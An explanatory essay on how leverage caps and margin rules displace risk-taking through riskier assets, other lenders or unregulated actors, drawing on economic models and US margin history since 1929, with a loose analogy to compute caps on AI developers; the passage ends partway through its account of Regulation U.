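# Do Leverage Caps Move Risk-Taking Elsewhere? Evidence from Finance and Its Bearing on AI Developers

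## What a leverage cap limits and how risk can move around it

A leverage cap limits how much an investor or firm may hold relative to its own money, or equity. Leverage is the ratio of assets to equity, so someone who puts up $1,000 and holds $10,000 of shares has leverage of 10:1. A cap of 5:1 would limit her to $5,000 of shares. Regulators impose such caps on people who trade shares and currencies, on banks and on some investment funds, because borrowing magnifies losses as well as gains.

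A leverage cap limits borrowing, and only where the rule applies, but the regulator wants to limit risk. An investor who has reached her broker's limit can borrow from someone else or use the borrowing she is allowed to buy more volatile assets. *Displacement* is risk-taking that moves elsewhere because of a cap. If displacement is large, the cap imposes costs but does little to reduce risk. If the risk reappears somewhere with weaker protections, the cap can leave people worse off than having no cap. A regulator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of displacement to decide how tight the cap should be and which lenders and products it should cover.

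The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and retail currency trading, had to make this judgement in 2010, after proposing that currency dealers collect from each retail customer a deposit worth 10% of the position, which caps leverage at 10:1. According to the CFTC's *Regulation of Off-Exchange Retail Foreign Exchange Transactions and Intermediaries* (2010), the proposed rules drew more than 9,100 comments, and individual traders commonly objected that the leverage limit would drive business offshore. The Commission replied that most customers do not choose a dealer on leverage alone, since otherwise they would already have left for foreign markets, some of which had no limit. That is a fair point about customers who had stayed under the older, looser US limit, but it is weaker when applied to the 10:1 cap, because a tighter cap gives customers more reason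 to leave.

The final rule set minimum deposits of 2% for major currency pairs and 5% for all others, which limited leverage to 50:1 and 20:1. A trade-press article, *CFTC retail FX rules fail to curb offshore trading*, reported a forecast by market participants, who had a stake in the matter, that retail business would keep moving abroad. By contrast, when ESMA (2018), the European Union's securities regulator, later renewed its own cap, it stated that the measure created no risk of regulatory arbitrage, meaning the movement of business to wherever the rules are lightest.

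### Margin, and when a cap binds

Regulators often write a leverage cap as a margin requirement, the minimum share of a position that the investor must fund with her own money. The cap is one divided by that share, so a 50% requirement permits 2:1 leverage and a 10% requirement permits 10:1.

Initial margin applies on the day of purchase, and maintenance margin applies for as long as the investor holds the position. The *Investor Bulletin* by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives an example. An investor buys $16,000 of securities with $8,000 of her own and $8,000 from her broker, the most she can borrow under the US initial requirement of 50% (Regulation T). The securities then fall to $12,000. She still owes $8,000, so her equity is $4,000 and her leverage has risen from 2:1 to 3:1 without any new borrowing. Her equity is still above the minimum maintenance requirement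 of 25%, or $3,000, but many brokers require 30 to 40%. At 40% she would need $4,800, and the broker could issue a margin call, a demand for the missing $800, and sell her securities if she cannot pay.

A cap binds only investors who would otherwise take more leverage than it allows, and many would not. Fortune, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calculated in *Margin Requirements, Margin Loans, and Margin Rates* that in the spring of 2000 owners of US margin accounts were borrowing on average a little over 40% of what the rules let them borrow. Some accounts were surely at the limit, but the average means that a modest tightening would have left many others untouched, with no risk-taking to displace. A study that averages over all investors will therefore understate how strongly the constrained ones respond.

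Investors can also take on leverage without a loan. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) distinguishes financial leverage, which comes from borrowing, from synthetic leverage, which comes from derivatives whose value follows that of another asset. For example, a fund can sign a swap with a bank and gain or lose as if it owned shares it never bought. Each route to financing or exposure is a *channel*, and a cap on broker loans limits only one of them.

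### What the investor can do next

The effect of leverage on risk follows from a short identity, which Pelster (2022), in *The leverage substitution*, uses to analyse retail trading:

position volatility = asset volatility × leverage

Volatility here means the typical size of an asset's ups and downs over some period. Position volatility measures the investor's gains and losses as a share of her own money. Suppose an investor with $1,000 uses 10:1 leverage to hold $10,000 of an asset that typically moves 1% a day. She typically gains or loses $100 a day, which is 10% of her equity.

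Now the regulator lowers the cap to 5:1. If she holds $5,000 of the same asset, her equity moves by 5% a day. If she instead holds $5,000 of an asset that moves 2% a day, her equity again moves by $100, or 10%, a day.

She can also borrow elsewhere. Suppose she takes out a $1,000 personal loan and deposits it with the broker alongside her own $1,000. The broker counts $2,000 of margin and permits a $10,000 position at 5:1. Only $1,000 of that margin is her own money, so her true leverage is still 10:1. The broker has complied with the rule, and anyone who studied only its records would see leverage cut in half and conclude that the cap had worked.

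The identity describes only one position, not a household's finances. If the $1,000 is a small part of her savings, a 10% daily swing in the account may matter little to her, and she may not bother to restore it.

### Three forms of displacement

In *risk shifting*, the same actor stays in the capped channel and chooses something riskier. The investor does this when she stays with her broker and buys the asset that moves 2%. A racegoer does much the same when her bookmaker halves the maximum stake and she switches from the favourite to a horse with longer odds.

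A regulator can make risk shifting harder by setting lower caps for more volatile assets. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did this when it used historical price data to justify a 30:1 cap for certain government bonds. The European caps set out in ESMA (2018) ranged from 30:1 for major currency pairs to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. But investors could still shift risk within a category, for example by switching from a stable share to a more volatile one, because all individual shares had the same 5:1 cap.

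*Migration* means that the same actor moves to a channel the cap does not reach, as with the personal loan. Fortune gives an everyday example from tax rules. After 1986, US taxpayers gradually lost the deduction for interest on many personal loans but kept it for loans that financed taxable securities. He suggested that an investor who used to buy shares with savings and a car with a loan might instead pay cash for the car and borrow to buy the shares. A margin cap gives her a reason to switch back to borrowing for the car and buying shares with savings, because US margin rules cover credit for buying securities but not car loans.

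In *reallocation*, actors the cap does not bind take on the activity. For example, a rule on minimum deposits stops a young couple from borrowing enough to buy a flat, and a landlord with more savings takes out a mortgage and buys it instead. Someone who looked only at the couple's finances would see a drop in borrowing and miss the landlord's mortgage, which is visible only in the whole market.

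Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, gives a general reason to expect migration and reallocation. Effective regulation puts the firms inside it at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business flows towards the unregulated. Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, consider the border between states as well as the one between regulated and less regulated firms. The European decision of 2018 prohibited anyone from knowingly helping to circumvent it, but a regulator has limited power over a broker on another continent. Even so, not every customer with an incentive to cross a border will do so, because opening a foreign account takes effort and a customer may trust a domestic broker more. The CFTC's reply to its critics relied on frictions like these, and their size is an empirical question.

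### How much moves, and to where

The *offset share* is the fraction of the reduction in the capped channel that reappears elsewhere because of the cap. Suppose a cap makes broker loans fall by $100 million, and other loans rise by $30 million. If the cap caused the whole rise, the offset share is 30%, and total borrowing is down by $70 million. If other loans would have grown by $20 million anyway in a rising market, the cap caused only $10 million of the rise, and the offset share is 10%.

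The offset share also depends on whether it is measured in loans or in volatility. Suppose broker loans fall by $100 million, no other loans rise, and investors respond only by buying more volatile shares. The offset share is then zero when measured in loans, but it could be anything up to 100% when measured in volatility, or higher if investors overshoot.

A cap that reduces total lending may not reduce total risk, because a dollar of lending can be more dangerous where it moves than where it was. If s is the offset share and k is the danger of a displaced dollar relative to a dollar in the capped channel, then for each unit of risk the cap removes, s × k units come back elsewhere. Total risk therefore rises when s × k is greater than 1. With an offset share of 30%, the new channel would have to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. With a share of 80%, 1.25 times is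 enough. Nobody can measure k that precisely, but the arithmetic shows that a cap can still reduce total risk when some lending moves elsewhere.

The FSB describes UK pension-related funds that hedged by borrowing through privately negotiated government bond repurchase agreements instead of using swaps backed by a clearing house. This hedging cost less, and lenders required far less margin than the clearing house would have. The funds could therefore raise their leverage, and in September 2022 leverage in such strategies amplified a crisis that the central bank had to step in to calm. Although no leverage cap had pushed the funds into repurchase agreements, the episode shows how a difference in margin between two channels can draw leverage into the more fragile one.

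### From leverage to compute

The same question arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. Compute and capital both let a developer attempt larger projects. Compute is the calculation that the developer's chips perform, and capital pays for the chips, buildings and staff. Training compute is used to build a model, and inference compute is used each time the model runs. A government could limit either kind of compute, and a government or cautious lenders could limit capital.

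Each form of displacement has a counterpart under a compute cap. Risk shifting would occur if a developer at its limit spent its remaining compute on a more hazardous kind of system. Migration would occur if it rented chips in a country without the rule, or put more computation into inference when the cap covered only training. Reallocation would occur if it gave up the project and a rival outside the rule took it on. If a cap removes 100 units of compute from regulated data centres and causes 30 to appear in unregulated ones, the offset share is 30%.

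The analogy is loose, though, which affects what evidence from finance can tell us about AI. The identity gives the exact proportion by which borrowed money magnifies the owner's gains and losses. Compute magnifies capability, but no comparable identity relates the two. Halving a developer's compute might reduce its model's capability by much less than half. Loans also add up in a way that compute may not. Thirty loans of $1 million finance about as much as one loan of $30 million, but training a model on thirty small groups of chips in different countries may be harder than training it on one large group, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

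The larger difference is who gets hurt. In the SEC's example, an investor buys a $50 share with $25 of borrowed money, the share falls to $15, and she loses her whole $25 and owes another $10 plus interest. The prospect of that loss gives her a reason to limit her own risk. The harms of a capable AI system may fall on people who had no part in building it, so a developer has less reason to welcome a limit and perhaps more reason to work around it. This is a difference of degree, because leveraged losses also spread to others. The FSB describes how forced sales push down prices for everyone who holds the same asset, and how a borrower's default passes losses to its lenders. Forced sales can grow quickly. Fortune calculates that, with a 25% maintenance requirement, an investor who cannot meet a margin call has to sell four dollars of stock for every dollar of the call.

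A compute cap forbids a developer to use more than a given amount of compute, while a threshold allows it to use more but triggers duties such as reporting or safety testing. Existing AI laws use compute figures as thresholds, so evidence about leverage caps bears more directly on proposals for stricter limits than on those laws. A developer might still keep a model just under a threshold to avoid the duties, but if the duties are light, it can exceed the threshold and comply, with no need to shift its risk-taking elsewhere.

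## What economic theory predicts

Economic models of leverage caps differ mainly in what people can do once the cap binds. In the simplest models, an investor can only change which assets she buys. In others, companies borrow on her behalf, she finds another lender, or someone else takes over the business.

### Buying riskier assets

In standard portfolio theory, every investor holds the same mix of risky assets, the one with the highest expected return per unit of volatility. She then sets her overall risk by keeping some cash or by borrowing to buy more of the mix. Fortune's *Margin Lending and Stock Market Volatility* applies this theory to a margin rule that limits borrowing. The rule doesn't affect an investor who wanted to borrow less than the limit, but one who wanted to borrow more can reach the risk she wanted only by switching to a riskier mix and borrowing against that.

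An example with invented numbers shows how far she goes. Suppose she can lend or borrow at 2%, and she scores each position by its expected return minus half the square of its volatility, a common way to model someone who likes return and dislikes risk. Without a cap, she chooses 4:1 leverage, which gives a score of 0.18 − 0.40²/2 = 0.10, or 10%. The regulator then imposes a cap of 2:1.

| Choice | Asset volatility | Asset return | Leverage | Position volatility | Position return | Score |
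|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mix, no cap | 10% | 6% | 4:1 | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| Same mix, capped | 10% | 6% | 2:1 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Riskier mix, capped | 15% | 7.75% | 2:1 | 30% | 13.5% | 9% |
| Riskiest mix, capped | 20% | 9% | 2:1 | 40% | 16% | 8% |

If she kept the same assets, the cap would cut her volatility from 40% to 20%. Her best available choice is the riskier mix, at 30%, which reverses half the reduction, so the offset share, measured in volatility, is 50%. The riskiest mix would restore her old volatility, but she would earn 16% instead of the 18% she earned before. The 50% depends on the numbers in this example, but an investor with these preferences never restores all of her old risk, because extra volatility from riskier assets always earns less than extra volatility from borrowing did.

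When many investors make this switch, they also move prices. Black (1972), in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Restricted Borrowing*, studied a market in which nobody can borrow. Frazzini and Heje Pedersen (2014), in *Betting against Beta*, extended the idea to investors who face different limits. Each investor in their model must satisfy

m × value of her assets ≤ her wealth

where m is 0.5 under a 50% margin requirement, 1 for someone who cannot borrow, and 1.25 for a fund that has to keep 20% of its money in cash. Their result concerns beta, which measures how strongly an asset moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If r is the riskless interest rate and ψ (psi) measures how tightly the limits bind on average, then

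expected return = r + ψ + beta × (market return − r − ψ)

Suppose r is 2% and the market is expected to return 8%. If no limit binds, ψ is zero, and shares with betas of 0.5 and 1.5 have expected returns of 5% and 11%. If ψ is 1%, their expected returns are 5.5% and 10.5%. Investors who cannot borrow enough bid up the high-beta share because it gives them more risk per dollar, and the higher price lowers its later return.

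Frazzini and Heje Pedersen found this pattern in US shares, 20 international share markets, bonds and futures. They also found that mutual funds and individual investors, who probably face tight limits on borrowing, held shares with average betas above one, while buyout funds, which borrow heavily, acquired firms with average betas below one. Jylhä (2018), in *Margin Requirements and the Security Market Line*, found that returns rose less steeply with beta when US margin rules were tighter. *Leverage constraints and asset prices* uses the average beta of actively managed mutual funds to gauge how much leverage they want but cannot have, and reports that this measure predicts the returns from buying low-beta assets with leverage and betting against high-beta ones.

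However, leverage limits may not explain the whole pattern. To match the size of the returns, Frazzini and Heje Pedersen had to assume that a large fraction of investors face severe constraints, and they left open whether that is realistic. One of their tests also contradicted the model, which implies higher returns on the strategy after funding tightens. They used a widening gap between bank lending rates and Treasury bill rates as a sign of tight funding, and found that lower returns followed.

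In their model, the supply of shares is fixed, so someone must hold every share. If constrained investors hold more high-beta shares, unconstrained investors hold fewer and buy low-beta shares with borrowed money instead. A leverage cap on some investors therefore redistributes the share market's risk without reducing it. The cap may still be worthwhile if the risk moves to people who can better afford the losses.

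### Banks under a flat capital ratio

For banks, the usual leverage cap is a capital ratio, the minimum share of assets that a bank must fund with equity. Koehn and Santomero (1980) applied portfolio theory to such a rule in *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*. They concluded that a higher ratio can lead a bank to choose a riskier portfolio and can even make it more likely to fail. Across the banking system, they found that a higher ratio could raise or lower the average chance of failure, but always widened the differences in that chance between banks. They suggested that regulators consider dropping capital ratios or applying them much more selectively.

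Kim and Santomero (1988), in *Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation*, explained why a flat capital ratio can fail to keep every bank's chance of insolvency below the level a regulator chooses. The regulator picks a ratio that would meet this target if every bank held a suitable mix of assets, but the ratio limits total assets relative to capital, not the mix. Cautious banks still meet the target, while banks whose risk aversion falls below a critical level comply with the ratio, switch to riskier assets and miss it. This is a weaker claim than Koehn and Santomero's, because a bank can miss the target and still be safer than it was before the rule.

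The remedy that Kim and Santomero derived is to require more equity against riskier assets. Their formula for the equity behind each dollar of an asset is

weight = (asset's return − cost of deposits) / (highest allowed return on equity − cost of deposits)

Suppose deposits cost 3% and a bank can choose between safe loans that return 4% and risky ones that return 6%. Under a flat 10% ratio, shareholders earn 13% on their equity from the safe loans and 33% from the risky ones. Now suppose the highest return on equity consistent with the regulator's safety target is 15%. The formula requires equity of 8.3% behind the safe loans and 25% behind the risky ones. Shareholders earn 15% on either kind, so the bank cannot raise its return by switching.

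To set the right risk weights, the regulator would need to know the expected return on every asset and how the returns move together, which can differ from bank to bank. Kim and Santomero thought the regulator could estimate these. That seems optimistic, because a bank usually knows more about its loans than its supervisor does, and the bank would profit from any asset whose weight was too low. European regulators' retail leverage caps, which are set by asset class, are a rougher version of risk weights, and they also leave room to choose riskier assets within each class.

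Furlong and Keeley (1989), in *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk-Taking*, disputed the claim that higher capital ratios encourage risk. In their model, a bank maximises the market value of its shares, and a public insurer repays depositors if the bank fails. This insurance rewards risk because shareholders keep the gains while the insurer covers part of the losses. They asked whether requiring the bank to hold more capital increases or reduces that reward.

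Suppose a bank with $5 of equity and $95 of insured deposits can put the $100 into either safe or risky loans. Ignoring interest, the safe loans will be worth $90 or $110 with equal probability, and the risky loans $70 or $130. In the bad case, the deposit insurer pays $5 if the bank chose the safe loans and $25 if it chose the risky ones. Because the insurer pays the extra $20 half the time, switching to risky loans is worth $10 to shareholders.

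The regulator now raises the capital ratio from 5% to 10%. If the bank cannot raise new equity, it must shrink to $50 of loans and $45 of deposits. In the bad case, the safe loans are worth $45 and the insurer pays nothing, while the risky loans are worth $35 and the insurer pays $10. Switching to the risky loans is now worth only $5. If the bank instead raises $5 of new equity and keeps $100 of loans, switching is still worth $10. Either way, the incentive to take risk does not grow. Furlong and Keeley concluded that a higher ratio reduces the insurer's exposure, provided regulators do not relax their other limits on a bank's size and assets.

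The dispute is about how owners value the worst outcomes. The portfolio model, which is based on average return and volatility, assumes that a larger possible loss always makes the owner worse off. But a shareholder in a failed bank loses only her equity. The working paper *Bank capital regulation* attributes the conflicting results partly to the portfolio model being unsuited to bankruptcy. Furlong and Keeley's approach is therefore more convincing for a bank with many shareholders and insured deposits, while the portfolio model is a better fit for a trader who bears her own losses.

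Other people may bear much of the harm from an AI developer's mistakes, as they do with an insured bank. Part of Furlong and Keeley's argument might apply to a compute cap, since a smaller project may offer a smaller reward for a hazardous choice. But a compute cap, unlike a capital ratio, does not make owners put up more of the money that absorbs losses.

### When companies borrow for their shareholders

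Shareholders can also get leverage from the companies they own. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller argued in 1958 that, without taxes and other frictions, a company cannot raise its value by borrowing, because shareholders who want leverage can borrow for themselves. Economists call this homemade leverage. A margin rule restricts this personal borrowing, which gives companies a reason to borrow for their shareholders.

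Suppose an investor has $1,000 and wants 4:1 exposure to a company's business, but a margin rule limits her to 2:1. The company, which has no debt, then borrows enough to buy back half its shares, so each $1 of its remaining shares carries exposure to $2 of assets. She borrows $1,000 and buys $2,000 of those shares, which gives her exposure to $4,000 of assets. If the assets fall by 1%, the shares fall by 2% and she loses 4% of her money, as she would have at 4:1 before the rule.

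Michael Goldberg applied this reasoning to margin rules in a working paper, *The relevance of margin regulations* (1982), and a 1985 article. As Fortune describes the mechanism, a higher margin requirement discourages investors from borrowing, so interest rates fall and companies respond by taking on more debt. In the extreme case, companies borrow until the interest rate is back where it started, and investors bear the same total leverage as before. Kupiec points out in *Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity* (1997) that share prices become more volatile in Goldberg's model because companies have more debt. A regulator who judged the rule by share-price volatility would conclude that it had increased risk, although investors' overall exposure had not changed.

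Companies replace all of the lost margin borrowing only under strong assumptions. They must be able to borrow as cheaply as investors could, and extra debt must not bring taxes, bankruptcy costs or restrictive loan terms that make it unattractive. Managers must notice that shareholders want leverage and be willing to supply it. Shareholders who do not want the extra risk must be able to undo it, for example by selling some shares and buying the company's bonds. If any of these conditions fails, companies replace only part of the lost borrowing.

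A partial response is still plausible. Senbet and Taggart argued in 1981 that companies have an incentive to adjust their financing when investors' borrowing and lending rates differ. But competition removes the profit from doing so, and any one company may end up indifferent to how much it borrows. Researchers who looked only at individual companies could therefore miss the response. It may also be hard to see in total corporate debt. Fortune puts margin debt at less than 2% of the value of the US stock market, so companies could replace all of it by adding that amount of debt.

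### Finding another lender

An investor who can borrow elsewhere will do so if the extra risk is worth more to her than the added cost of the uncapped channel. Let q be the extra exposure she would buy there, v its average value to her per dollar, c the extra interest and fees per dollar, and F the fixed cost of moving, such as the trouble of opening a foreign account. She moves if

q × v > q × c + F

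The investor in the table illustrates the condition. Suppose she keeps the best mix and is at the 2:1 cap. A little more leverage would raise her expected return by 4% per unit, but she would need 2% per unit to compensate for the added risk. She would therefore pay up to 2 percentage points above her broker's rate for the first extra dollar. At 3:1 she would pay only 1 point more, and at 4:1 nothing more. If an outside lender charges 1 point more than the broker, she borrows until she reaches 3:1. The cap had cut her loans from three times her equity to one, and the outside lender brings them back up to two. This replaces half of the lost borrowing, so the offset share in loans is 50%. If the outside lender charges 2 points more, the offset share is zero.

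In Frazzini and Heje Pedersen's model, ψ measures this willingness to pay as a weighted average over all investors. Researchers can observe it more directly where unregulated lenders post their prices, as some shadow lenders did in China. For an AI developer, the added cost of avoiding a compute cap depends partly on how easily other inputs can replace compute in research.

The fixed cost of moving keeps small investors where they are. At 1 percentage point of extra interest, moving from 2:1 to 3:1 leverage is worth 0.5% of this investor's equity a year, which is $5 on $1,000 and $500 on $100,000. If moving costs her $50 a year in time and trouble, she stays if she has $1,000 and moves if she has $100,000. Most customers could therefore stay under a cap even as much of the money moves elsewhere.

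Risk shifting and migration are also substitutes. Once she has moved to the 15% mix, the most she would pay for outside credit falls from 2 points to 1.25. If a regulator stops her from buying riskier assets, an outside loan becomes more attractive to her, so a researcher who measures only one response could mistake a switch to the other for a reduction in risk.

Derivatives can bring the cost of moving close to zero. Kupiec argues that once investors can trade a derivative with a lower margin requirement than the shares it follows, the derivative's requirement limits speculators and the one on shares no longer does. An investor may also misjudge the cost and move when she would be better off staying, for example because she overlooks the chance that an offshore broker will keep her deposit.

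### When others take over the business

Goodhart's boundary problem is the flow of business towards firms just outside a rule. It can arise even if no customer wants more leverage, because outside firms only have to offer better terms. Kim and Santomero expected this effect from their own remedy, which requires banks to hold more equity against risky loans. Banks would try to charge more for those loans, and less regulated lenders with similar products could then undercut them.

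Guillaume Plantin modelled an extreme version in *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (2015). Banks in his model issue deposit-like claims that people use to make payments, and they take on too much leverage because they ignore how their failure would hurt those people. A capital requirement corrects this, but banks can avoid it through an opaque shadow sector. A tighter requirement gives them more reason to use that sector, so the total risk to holders of these claims can rise. The best policy may then be a looser requirement, which leaves banks so little reason to trade in the shadow sector that its market dries up.

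Julien Bengui and Javier Bianchi reached a more favourable conclusion in *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages*, a 2018 working paper. Macroprudential policy aims to protect the financial system as a whole. In their model, people borrow too much because each ignores how her own distress would push down prices for everyone else, and the regulator can tax the debt of only some of them. Those it taxes borrow less, which makes a crisis less likely, so the others feel safer and borrow more. This leakage weakens the policy but does not necessarily justify a milder one. In their calculations, the policy was still beneficial on average even when leakage was large.

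Both results depend on how the unregulated side responds. In Plantin's model, the rule helps to sustain the shadow market, whereas in Bengui and Bianchi's, unregulated borrowers respond to a real improvement in safety. A regulator who relied on Bengui and Bianchi's model in a market that resembled Plantin's would tighten the rule too far.

*Margin Regulation and Volatility* (Brumm et al., 2015) models a rule that limits borrowing against one kind of asset but not another. Raising the margin requirement on the regulated asset may barely change that asset's volatility but make the unregulated one noticeably less volatile, so a study of the regulated asset alone could miss the benefit. Volatility fell most in the model when margin requirements covered all assets and rose in good times, which supports wide coverage.

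### When a leaky cap does harm

A leaky cap raises total harm only if s × k is greater than 1, where s is the offset share and k is the harm per unit in the new channel relative to the capped one. If the risk moves to several places, s × k is calculated for each place and the results are added. For example, suppose 20% of the risk moves to home loans that are half as dangerous as margin loans, and 10% moves to an offshore broker that is four times as dangerous. The sum is (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 4) = 0.5, so the cap removes half as much harm as it would without a leak.

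Home loans could well be less dangerous than margin loans in a falling market. Fortune notes that a broker can demand repayment of a margin loan when prices drop, while a home-equity loan or corporate bond typically has a fixed term. Borrowers who move to such loans may be just as indebted, but fewer of them have to sell in a crash. A cap on margin loans that causes this shift can therefore fail to protect individual investors but still help steady the market.

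A regulator can also tighten a cap too far, even if the tightening is beneficial overall. Suppose lowering a cap from 20:1 to 10:1 removes 100 units of risk but sends 20 elsewhere, where each unit is twice as harmful. The net benefit is 100 − 40 = 60. Lowering the cap again to 5:1 removes another 50 units but sends 30 elsewhere, for a net benefit of 50 − 60 = −10. The overall offset share is only a third (50 of 150 units), and the 5:1 cap is still better than the original 20:1 cap by 50 units, but the regulator would have done better to stop at 10:1. When deciding whether to tighten a cap further, the regulator therefore needs to know the offset share for that step, which may be much higher than the average. It also has to count the loss to investors who can no longer hold a position they valued.

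Some caps could raise volatility without displacing any risk. Kupiec and Steven Sharpe modelled a market in which margin rules constrain the investors most willing to bear risk. If the rules bind when prices are high, they limit buying in a boom and reduce volatility. If they bind after a fall, investors who would have bought at the low price cannot borrow to do so, and prices fall further. Higher volatility after a cap is therefore not enough to show that risk moved elsewhere.

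### Predictions that the evidence can test

- Investors who were above a new cap should move into more volatile assets, while similar investors below it should not. If they bear their own losses, their position volatility should still end up lower than before. Full restoration would count against the portfolio model.
- After an increase in capital ratios, Kim and Santomero's model implies riskier loans at the banks least averse to risk. Furlong and Keeley's implies no increase unless regulators relax another limit. Loan records from before and after a change can help to decide between them.
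- If Goldberg was right, corporate borrowing should rise after regulators raise margin requirements and fall after they lower them.
- Migration should shrink as outside credit becomes more expensive, and larger accounts should be more likely to move. If investors do not respond to the price of outside credit, the migration condition leaves out something important, such as trust or ignorance of the alternatives.
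- Reallocation should appear as growth at lenders or investors the cap does not bind, most of all in places where the cap binds hardest. Total lending should then fall by less than lending in the capped channel, and the difference gives the offset share.

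## US margin rules since 1929

The United States has the longest record of limits on borrowing to buy shares. It begins in 1928 and 1929, shortly before the first federal margin rule, when the Federal Reserve tried to keep bank money out of the stock market.

### The loans "for others"

Investors who bought shares on credit in the 1920s usually borrowed from their brokers. The brokers borrowed in turn in the call-loan market, where a lender could demand repayment at any time. New York banks lent there on their own account, and they also arranged loans for banks elsewhere in the country and for a group that official statistics called "others". Just before the 1929 crash, companies had supplied 56% of the money that the six largest New York banks placed for others, individuals 20%, investment trusts 14% and foreign customers 10%, according to a breakdown cited in *Security Loans at Banks and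 Nonbanks* (Fortune, 2002).

The Federal Reserve could influence banks because it lent to them. It raised its lending rate from 3.5% to 5% during 1928. In February 1929 it went further and wrote that a bank had no reasonable claim to central bank credit if it borrowed to make or maintain speculative loans. The Federal Reserve Board (1930) called this policy "direct pressure" in its annual report for 1929. The policy was looser than a cap because it set no maximum, but like a cap on one type of lender, it restrained banks and left all other lenders free. Time magazine later described loans from nonbank lenders as beyond the Federal Reserve's control, and said that people often called them "bootleg loans".

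Lending for others grew quickly. Loans on stocks and bonds at New York member banks reached a record $3.82 billion in January 1928, according to the resolution printed in the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Brokers' Loans* (1928). That spring, bank credit stopped growing, but the Board reported that brokers' loans kept rising very rapidly because companies lent brokers cash from their earnings or from selling securities. From July to September 1929, nonbank lenders supplied all the growth in stock-exchange loans. Their lending rose by about $1 billion in the four months after June, while the large New York banks' own loans to brokers were no higher in mid-October than their average over the previous four years. By late 1929, according to Fortune, lending for others accounted for nearly 60% of the New York banks' security loans and about a third of all reported security loans in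 the country.

This looks like almost complete displacement, but calculating the offset share requires knowing how much the banks would have lent if the Federal Reserve had not intervened. If they would have supplied the whole extra $1 billion, other lenders replaced all of it and the offset share was 100%. If they would have supplied only $200 million more, at most $200 million of the new lending was displacement, and the other $800 million had other causes.

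High interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation for why companies and individuals lent to brokers. Call-loan rates reached 20% in the spring of 1929. *The work of the Stock Exchange*, by the exchange's economist J. Edward Meeker, blamed these rates on both the growth in borrowing and the Federal Reserve's restrictive policy, and argued that they only drew in more money from other lenders. But high rates were partly a result of pressure on banks, because when banks hold back, brokers have to offer more, and the higher rate attracts companies with idle cash. *Time* reported that after the Reserve banks raised their rate to 5%, companies and individuals withdrew their bank deposits and lent the money on the call market themselves. High rates are a separate explanation only if the boom would have raised them and drawn in the same lenders without any action by the Federal Reserve.

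The timing gives that alternative some support. The share of loans arranged for others had risen throughout the 1920s, well before the Federal Reserve tightened. Banks' own loans to New York brokers were still growing late in 1928, from $1.9 billion in October to $2.56 billion in December, according to FRED's *All Member Banks, Classification of Loans*. Nonbank lending did not jump after the warning of February 1929. It stayed fairly constant from April to June, and banks supplied most of the growth in June.

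High call-loan rates do not fully explain the surge in nonbank lending, because rates eased markedly between August and October, just as that lending surged. The Board thought that much of the money came from new investment trusts, which sold their own shares to the public and lent part of the proceeds to brokers. The boom was therefore creating lenders as well as borrowers. Pressure on the banks probably better explains the fall in their share of the lending than the growth in the total.

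Some of the lending was also circular. Suppose a trust sells $100 of new shares to investors who borrow $50 from their brokers, and the trust then lends the $100 back to the brokers. Brokers' loans from others rise by $100, although the public has borrowed only $50 to buy shares. Fortune cites Wilford Eiteman, an economist of the time, who calculated that brokers' loans would have fallen in 1929 after subtracting all the cash companies received from new issues. The calculation is an extreme case because it assumes that the companies withdrew all of that cash from the market, but it shows how far the loan totals could exaggerate new speculation.

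### The week of the crash

In the week of 23–30 October 1929, as share prices collapsed, banks outside New York withdrew $707 million in brokers' loans and other lenders withdrew $1,381 million. New York banks replaced a little under half of this by increasing their own loans by $993 million, so brokers' loans fell by $1,095 million in total. Meeker called the New York banks' lending courageous, but he worked for the exchange and had reason to be grateful. The economist Irving Fisher, in *The stock market crash*, credited the Federal Reserve for supplying money to replace the "bootleg" loans.

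The nonbank lenders had made the market more fragile, out of proportion to their share of the lending. They had no lasting relationship with the brokers and could not borrow from a central bank, and the Board wrote that banks already knew they would have to take over such loans in an emergency. But banks outside New York withdrew too, so nonbank lenders alone do not explain the flight.

The pressure on banks may have helped during the crash, even if it had failed during the boom. New York's large banks had kept down their own loans to brokers, which left them room to lend. Their loans and investments rose by $1.4 billion that week, while the New York Reserve Bank lent to them freely and bought $150 million of government securities. The Board claimed that its policy had conserved credit for such needs, but it was defending its own record, and it also attributed the banks' caution to their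 own worries about speculation. Still, a full account of the displacement has to weigh the banks' spare capacity against the fragility of the loans that replaced theirs.

In the last three months of 1929, loans to New York brokers fell by $4.5 billion, while banks' security loans to other borrowers rose by $0.6 billion, about an eighth as much. The Board treated the rise as a shift from one set of borrowers to another. No cap caused this shift, but investors who lost their broker's credit could evidently replace some of it with a bank loan.

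In late 1931 the New York Clearing House, an association of banks, forbade its members to arrange brokers' loans for nonbank customers, and the Banking Act of 1933 extended the ban to all banks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then stopped brokers from borrowing from anyone except Federal Reserve member banks and other banks that the Board approved. Congress did not repeal that restriction until 1996. By the mid-1930s, New York banks made virtually all their call loans for their own accounts. The bans were partly responsible, but few investors wanted to borrow to buy shares after the crash anyway.

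### Rules that followed the borrowers

The 1934 Act also gave the Federal Reserve the power to set margin requirements, and over the next four decades the Board extended them to one group of lenders after another.

| Regulation | Adopted | Whom it limits | The way round that it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1934 | Brokers who lend to customers | – |
| U | 1936 | Banks | Borrowing from a bank instead of a broker |
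| G | 1968 | Other US lenders | Borrowing from lenders who were neither banks nor brokers |
| X | 1971 | The borrowers themselves | Borrowing abroad |

Fortune explains that the Board adopted Regulation U because it recognised that Regulation T would be ineffective if investors could easily get the same loan from a bank. The Board was acting on a forecast, so the rule is not evidence that many investors had already moved to banks. Regulation U covers loans for buying or holding shares when the borrower also pledges shares as collateral. Banks must ask larger borrowers to state the purpose of the loan.

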